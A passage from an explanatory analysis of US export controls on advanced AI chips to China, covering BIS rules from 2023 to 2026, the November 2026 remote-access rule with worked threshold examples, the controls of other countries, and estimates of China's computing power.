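A year later, BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover the A800 and H800. It also began requiring licences for sales to more than 40 other countries and to any company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in a D:5 country. BIS was worried that Chinese companies would buy through intermediaries or their own foreign subsidiaries.

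In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Another Chinese customer had apparently ordered it. In November the US government told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In December BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, to slow China's efforts to make advanced chips itself.

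A manufacturer knows what it is making but often has to take the customer's word for who will use it. In January 2025, BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. Manufacturers now have to presume that any logic chip made with advanced transistor technology is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if the designer is one that BIS trusts, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip. (The November 2026 rule on remote access also removed some of these options for designers in certain countries.)

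This was a sensible response to the Huawei case, because a front company would place its order as an unknown designer. It is harder on honest start-ups, which must now prove that their chips are harmless before anyone will make them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. It divided countries into three groups:

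| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A national limit, with extra room for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo | Near-total ban |

The limit for a country in the second group was a combined TPP of 790 million up to the end of 2027.

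790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Under the US AI Diffusion Rule, orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count towards a country's cap. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful AI models, unless the developer had published them.

The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Limiting chip exports to a country would have helped with both, since smugglers would have had fewer chips to divert. But it would have restricted countries that had done nothing wrong. Poland, a member of NATO and the EU, would have had worse access than Germany, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's single market. Nvidia lobbied hard against the rule.

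In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. According to Morrison Foerster, the surviving parts include the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

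The November rule also restores a narrower version of the idea. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, sellers need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller files reports.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries have a loophole?

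The Diffusion Rule's status was unresolved for a year and a half, which caused a dispute about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The 2023 rule had named these subsidiaries explicitly. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for every country, so a separate provision for them seemed unnecessary. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it became unclear which rule, if any, applied to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

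On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on this. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that companies needed a licence to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. The article suggested that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese firms buy these chips without licences, though BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule only about a year before. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers regarded it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

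The officials have a reasonable case. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was maintaining a presumption of denial for these subsidiaries, which would have been pointless if they didn't need licences. But a review policy only governs how officials decide applications. The licence requirement has to come from another provision, and that provision was unclear. Morrison Foerster describes confusion since May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, and says the November rule "restores" earlier requirements. It seems likely that BIS never meant to let the subsidiaries buy freely, but left the rules unclear enough for a seller to argue that it could supply them without a licence.

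### Affiliates of listed companies

In a separate rule in September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Stakes are added together, so the rule would also cover a company that is 30% owned by one listed firm and 20% by another. Previously, a listing applied only to the named organisation, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying.

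The rule extending end-user controls to affiliates had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November 2025, after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, and estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications.

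The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the expanded end-user controls for affiliates suspended through January 10, 2027, without giving a reason.

The suspension makes little difference for AI chips if the parent is Chinese, because the headquarters rule covers the subsidiary anyway. It matters more for less advanced goods. For example, a company wholly owned by a listed Chinese firm can still buy ordinary servers, as long as the seller has no sign that the company will pass them to its parent.

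### The January 2026 rule for the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January 15 rule put the decision into effect by allowing case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

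Supporters of these sales argue that they pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and selling it to them gives up one of America's clearest advantages. The rule's conditions are an attempt to satisfy both groups.

The first set protects American customers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule's introduction states this limit in chips shipped and the regulation itself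 states it in TPP, but for a single model the two limits are the same.

Under the volume cap, a chip made only for China, such as the A800, H800 or H20, would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American customers.

A second set of conditions concerns the users. Military and weapons-related buyers and organisations on the Entity List can't qualify. The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and its know-your-customer checks, and the exporter must list any remote users the buyer expects in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS approves. These promises are hard to verify from Washington, as officials found with exported computers in the 1990s.

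Third, the independent laboratory tests must take place in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States before they can go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from any other country, including those sent directly from Taiwan.

Routing the chips to China through the United States also lets the government charge for the sale, by applying a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The charge probably falls on the import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

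### What has actually reached China?

In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his authority to publish licensing records that are normally secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

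The committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. That list doesn't by itself block chip exports, and BIS uses a different definition of a military user. Still, it is awkward for one department to call a company military while another licenses chip sales to it on the condition that it isn't. The committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts.

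An approval is only permission to sell. The records mark these entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

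By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and introduced its own case-by-case import licences. In August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

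Storing chips in Hong Kong complies with both governments' rules, because American export law treats it as part of China but it is outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November, pending Beijing's permission to move them. American law counts those chips as already exported to China, though hardly any Chinese company can use them yet.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that figure. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Nvidia may not have recorded the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high. On November 17 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume.

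### One order, step by step

Suppose Nvidia receives an order for 1,000 H200s in December 2026 from the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer. Neither the subsidiary nor its parent is on the Entity List. Nvidia wants to ship the chips directly from Taiwan.

| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does US law apply? | Yes. TSMC made the chips abroad, but with American software and equipment. |
| Classification | 3A090, because the TPP of 15,800 is well above 4,800. |
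| Destination | Singapore, which has needed a licence since November unless the buyer is American-owned. |
| End user | The parent is in China, so Nvidia would need a licence wherever the subsidiary was. |
| End use | Nvidia has to ask what the chips are for and who will use them remotely. |
| Exceptions | None fits. |
| Review policy | Presumption of denial. |

Nvidia could apply, but it should expect a refusal.

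If the parent ordered the same chips for a data centre in Shenzhen, Nvidia could ask for case-by-case review. It would have to bring the chips through the United States, pay the tariff, have samples tested and stay within the volume cap. The application would then have a fair chance of US approval, but the retailer would still need the Chinese government's permission to import the chips.

The Chinese parent has a better chance than its subsidiary in Singapore because the January rule covers only buyers located in China or Macau. This seems odd, and BIS didn't explain why it limited the rule this way. Officials may have wanted to keep the new policy narrow, or to stop Chinese companies from building up computing power in places where it is harder to track.

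An American cloud company in Singapore could buy the 1,000 chips without a licence, provided Nvidia reported the sale and the data centre wasn't going to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. The November rule mainly concerns the second condition. An organisation on the Entity List would face a presumption of denial even in Shenzhen.

### What other governments control

The United States can restrict AI chips mostly by itself because American companies design nearly all the best ones. It needs more help from other countries to restrict the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms lead in several other kinds of equipment. After negotiations with Washington, both countries introduced export licence requirements without naming China as the target. Japan's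 took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands' took effect that September and covered some of ASML's machines.

Some governments have also imposed their own controls. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers. A month later, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice before American AI chips leave the country. Malaysia was trying to show the United States that it took smuggling seriously, but it still appeared on the November list.

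These countries acted separately because they couldn't agree on the controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members, including Russia, add items to the common list by consensus. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has been able to block new controls on technology it wants to buy. The common list still includes whole computers, measured by APP, but not the American thresholds for AI chips. Several members, including Britain, France and Japan, have responded by adopting matching national controls on items such as quantum computers. This is faster than reaching consensus, but each government writes its own version, so one country's controls may miss items that another's cover.

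In October 2025 China announced a rule similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export some products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China suspended the rule a month later under the same truce that suspended the American affiliates rule.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website, app or programming interface. It would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry told exporters that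 most AI technology would remain free to export, and said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

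## Can a restricted company rent computing power that it may not buy?

China's draft controls exempt foreigners who only use an AI model over the internet. American rules had a similar exemption for rented chips until November 2026, so a company in Shanghai that couldn't import an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. It can still rent some, but a foreign data centre now needs a US licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

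### Why renting was allowed

A customer who rents chips sends a program and data to the data centre over the internet. The chips run the program there, and the customer downloads the result. A finished language model with 70 billion parameters might be a 70-gigabyte file. Training it may have taken thousands of chips months, but the file downloads in about ten minutes over a common office connection.

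Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS did not regard computing time as any of these. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of foreigners using commercial software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it.

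This was a reasonable position when companies mostly rented computers to run websites and office software. But a lawyer at NSF had already pointed out the gap in 1985, noting that a Soviet-bloc scientist barred from a university supercomputer could try to buy computer time from Boeing.

By 2025 some Chinese developers were using the gap to train AI. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers had about 2,400 chips, roughly three times what a data centre can now provide without a licence.

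According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), it wasn't illegal for data centres in South-East Asia to sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But BIS had warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer's model would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres with Chinese customers. An operator that relied on BIS's published advice may therefore still face questions about what it did before the rule.

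### A proposed identity check and a bill in Congress

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, check who really owned the account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

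The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Trump had signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added the requirement to report on training. The department hadn't issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for that requirement. He left his own order in place, so the department could still require the identity checks.

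The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself. A 2018 law lets BIS regulate the export and re-export of items, and their transfer within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The House passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate.

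BIS based its November rule on the 2018 law, so the rule regulates renting indirectly, through the supply of chips to data centres.

### What the November rule requires

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after BIS announced it. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it, and comments close on January 19, 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

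*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to BIS. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The officials who have to enforce the rule may therefore not have chosen its wording.

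A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 countries are those under US arms embargoes, including China. A volume is significant if the combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12 million. The rule covers AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

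Officials review applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy the same chips.

American export law usually doesn't cover a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts. In this rule, BIS also removed that exemption, so a Malaysian company can't avoid the licence requirement by building controlled chips into a server that is otherwise Malaysian.

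The rule seems to leave a large gap. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not the sale of Nvidia chips to a data centre in Virginia, so a Chinese company that rents chips there appears to be outside it. The risk is smaller than in Malaysia, because American authorities can more easily question the provider and obtain its records. But the customer identification rule of 2024 would have covered such a customer, and the November rule doesn't replace it.

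### How many chips is that?

The figure of 760 H100s assumes a TPP of about 15,800 for each chip. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit within the allowance. Nvidia's B300, for example, does about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000.

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

These would fit in 28 servers. Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $20 million at the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, so a Chinese hospital or a small software company is unlikely to reach the limit. A leading AI developer would reach it at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to over 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size that some laws use to define the largest models, would take 760 H100s more than ten years at the efficiency assumed earlier.

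Only the computing power that goes to restricted companies counts towards the threshold, so a data centre can be much bigger than 760 chips and still not need a licence. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, has 10,000 H100s and five customers:

| Customer | H100s | TPP (millions) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German carmaker | 8,000 | 126.4 | No |
| Singapore games studio with a Chinese parent | 400 | 6.3 | Yes |
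| Beijing start-up, through a Malaysian reseller | 300 | 4.7 | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| Macau hotel group | 200 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | 1,100 | 17.4 | Probably not, because of an exception for this use |

The three customers that count have 900 chips between them.

900 × 15,800 = 14.2 million

That is above the threshold. If the hotel group left, the total would fall to 11.1 million and the operator wouldn't need a licence.

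This calculation adds the customers' computing power together, as Morrison Foerster's description of the rule implies. However, the introduction by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has a separate allowance. In that case, none of the three would come close to using it up. A cautious operator will use the combined total until BIS clarifies this.

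### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the computing power at "linked" data centres, which are sites connected to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose the Johor operator, after losing the hotel group, also rents 100 H100s to a Shenzhen company at a second site in Indonesia. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked, which would bring the total to 12.6 million.

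Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. Separation would make the count easier to prove, but it would also make a data centre less efficient, because the operator couldn't use one group's idle chips to serve the other.

A Chinese company could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500, without any operator exceeding the limit. This would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips would have to exchange results over slow connections between sites. It would work much better for answering users' questions, because each site could run its own copies of a finished model. The threshold therefore restricts training AI more than using it.

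### Changes of use and existing customers

If a data centre that started with only local customers later takes on Chinese ones and crosses the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years ago and somebody else bought them. A Malaysian company that buys second-hand servers has the same duty. Without this provision, an operator could fill a building with chips for a local bank and rent them to ByteDance a month later.

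Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which by a simple count gives them until February 17, 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so a slow decision in Washington could force an operator to cut off a customer.

The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is less sure of its power over services that were already running, because the chips are in place and nobody is exporting anything. The threat is still serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two.

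### The exception for recommender systems

Shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which product or video to show someone next. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial systems of this kind, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. Garekar says TikTok's local operations, for example, might benefit.

Without the exception, the rule would have disrupted ordinary apps with hundreds of millions of users. But the exception depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same chips can train a language model overnight. ByteDance, which created TikTok, also develops some of China's leading AI models. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to such a company for recommendations has to be confident that the company uses them for nothing else.

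### Five countries that need licences

A separate rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who ends up using them, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The exemption for American-owned companies depends on monthly reports, according to Stan.

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system. Microsoft can bring in 10,000 chips and file reports, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for permission and wait. Microsoft would still need a licence for chips it planned to rent to Chinese companies above the threshold.

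Governments have a reason to cooperate, because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. BIS might restrict imports from such a country, tighten the licence requirements that apply to it or put companies there on the Entity List.

The November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for exporting model weights. The five countries face no national limits on the number of chips.

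### How would a provider check its customers?

Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. In 2023, the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar know-your-customer (KYC) duties for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all customers and revise it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would need enough technical staff to use the reports, and would try to persuade other countries to adopt the same rules so that customers couldn't avoid them by using a provider abroad.

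Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented computing power would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut it off at any time.

The November rule makes data centres and chip exporters investigate who owns and controls their customers, though it doesn't set up this scheme. Suppose a software company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,200 H100s from the Johor operator for six months. The order has a total processing performance (TPP) of 19 million, so the operator has to know whether the customer is a restricted company.

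The operator would first check the company's registration and find out who is paying, then trace the owners. If the only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the operator has to find out who owns that company, and continue until it reaches the ultimate parent. If the parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou, the customer counts as Chinese.

If the owners are Singaporean, the operator still needs to ask who will use the chips, because the company might be a reseller with customers in Beijing. The operator should also check the names of everyone involved against the Entity List. It can then add the computing power in the order to what it already provides to restricted companies, and decide whether to accept the order, apply for a licence or offer fewer chips.

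The operator has to repeat some of these checks during the six months, because the customer might be sold to a Chinese company or start subletting its chips.

Some cases will be hard even for an honest operator. Ownership records are secret in some countries. A Chinese founder may also move a company's headquarters to Singapore while most of the engineers stay in China, and the operator must then judge whether the move was real.

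### What can a provider see without reading the data?

A cloud company knows who opened an account, how they pay and which internet addresses they connect from. It also knows how many chips of each type the customer rents, for how long, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them.

A provider could often use these records to spot a large training run without opening the customer's files. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, with regular bursts of data between them. A service that answers users' questions is busier in the daytime and needs fewer connections between groups of chips.

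A cloud provider would find it hard to tell what a customer's model is for. A model that finds weaknesses in software for a bank's security team may look the same from outside as one that does so for an army's hackers. The provider might also confuse a large recommender system with a language model, particularly as the designs of the two become more similar. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may see only one large account, even though hundreds of users are behind it.

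How much an operator knows about the users of its site also depends on the type of contract. Some operators provide only a building, electricity and cooling, and their customers install and run their own servers. Such an operator may know little more than how much power each row of servers uses, yet it may be the company that the authorities ask about Chinese users.

Providers could learn more by inspecting customers' programs and data, but a drug company wouldn't want its cloud provider reading its research. Encryption also makes inspection harder, and some newer AI chips can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it. For the recommender exception, a provider will probably have to rely on the customer's written promise and look for activity that doesn't fit it.

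### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the rule have a strong argument from consistency. Before it, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy 2,000 H100s but could rent the same chips, in the same building, without one. If BIS was right to fear that Chinese companies would use the chips to develop weapons or plan cyberattacks, it made little difference who owned them. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

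That is harder to reconcile with the rest of American policy. By May, BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China. They weren't Nvidia's newest, but a company in Shenzhen that owns an H200 is much harder to cut off than one that rents it from a data centre in Johor. By Egan and Heim's argument, Washington might do better to let Chinese companies rent more of their chips instead of owning them, provided the data centres reported honestly.

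The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in the five countries, but it also limits their sales to some of the largest customers in Asia. They will also have to pay for the ownership checks, and even legitimate foreign customers may prefer a provider that asks fewer questions. Cloud companies have the most to gain from clearer rules on counting, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way sites are added together to be among the main subjects of public comments.

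Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centre and cloud projects brought in 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and that those that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

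Malaysia's government has responded cautiously. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply but asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He can't exempt those investors, however, because American law applies to the chips whoever buys them.

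Singapore said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to give its own companies "trusted access" to chips. It also said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

The rule could push some of these customers towards suppliers outside American control. A Malaysian operator that has waited months for a licence might consider Huawei's chips, and a Chinese company that can't rent abroad has another reason to use Chinese chips at home. Garekar sees a tension between the rule and Washington's efforts to persuade South-East Asia to adopt American technology. Still, BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may break American law, and operators outside China can switch only if Huawei has chips to spare for export.

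Enforcement may be the rule's biggest weakness. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, and that the government plans to notify them all once Washington officially sends the requirements. But Johari told parliament that the authorities don't have proper records of who buys the chips, and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that American investigators did little to help with its inquiries into companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips.

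A list of importers would help Malaysia find the chips, but it wouldn't name the customers who rent them. Only the data centres have records of those customers, and an operator that earns most of its income from one Chinese customer has little reason to look closely at who owns that customer.

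## Have restrictions slowed the countries they target?

Export controls can slow a country down even when its companies evade them, because smuggled chips can cost more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled AI chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money.

Chinese AI companies trail American ones, but they might have trailed even if China could have bought whatever it liked, and nobody can observe what would have happened then. The answer also depends on what you measure. A country can have fewer chips, worse chips or smaller clusters because of restrictions and still produce good AI models. None of those measures shows whether its weapons programmes have suffered.

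### Tianhe-2 and its successors

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) used Intel processors to build Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 ranking from June 2013. NUDT planned to raise the machine's peak speed from 55 to about 100 petaflops in 2015 with newer Intel chips, but the US government refused Intel a licence to supply them. In February 2015, BIS also put the university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. BIS said it believed China was using Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine for "nuclear explosive activities".

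In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. It ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed processors.

The refusal can't have started the work on TaihuLight, though critics of export controls often cite the machine as proof that the refusal backfired. TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after the listings, and designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years. Its designers had already put an earlier Sunway chip into a supercomputer in 2011. The refusal probably did strengthen the case in Beijing for paying for such chips. It also delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2, because NUDT had to design its own accelerators, and the upgraded machine didn't enter the ranking until 2018.

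TaihuLight was also less useful than its score suggested. It reached 0.37 petaflops on the memory-heavy test, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Chinese scientists still did excellent research on it, including prize-winning simulations of the atmosphere and of an earthquake.

The United States listed more Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021. China's leading centres stopped submitting their best machines to the ranking, apparently to avoid further sanctions, and outsiders learned about two exascale machines mainly from scientific papers. The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced what Washington knows about Chinese computing. In June 2026, LineShine entered the ranking in first place, five years after BIS listed its host, the Shenzhen centre. LineShine uses only about 15% more electricity per operation than El Capitan, so the remaining gap in this kind of computing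 is small.

Rankings can't show whether the refusal achieved its stated purpose, because a weapons laboratory doesn't need the world's fastest computer. No public evidence shows whether China's nuclear work slowed.

In the 1980s the United States refused to sell the Indian Institute of Science the Cray it wanted, but allowed India a less powerful one for weather forecasting. In 1988 India founded a state computing centre, which built a parallel supercomputer from British processors by 1991. The United States also denied Pakistan a Cray. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but personal computers were enough to design a simple bomb, so the refusals could have delayed only more advanced ones.

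Another reason these cases are a poor guide to AI is that the AI industry needs millions of processors. TaihuLight needed about 41,000, and a country can make that many working processors, at great expense, even if most of those it produces are faulty.

### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese organisations could use AI chips equivalent in total to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

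| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips are the most reliable because they draw on company reports. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable because it adds an allowance for undiscovered contracts to the known clusters abroad. A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated the total from what China's AI models need for training and everyday use, and got nearly the same result.

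For a rough idea of what free trade would have produced, start with Nvidia's statement in 2023 that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If China had acquired a fifth of that, it would have had

0.2 × 20 million = 4 million H100-equivalents

inside the country, compared with about 1.8 million in the first three rows of the table. Chinese demand might have grown more slowly than American demand, so the true loss could be smaller. But on these numbers the controls have cost China about half the computing power it would have had at home, and renting abroad has made up for nearly half of that loss.

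Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI computing power has gone since 2022. About 10% ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. The gap between individual sites can be wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The American controls don't explain all of the shortage in 2026, because Beijing has been holding up imports of H200s that Washington had approved.

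### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million.

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

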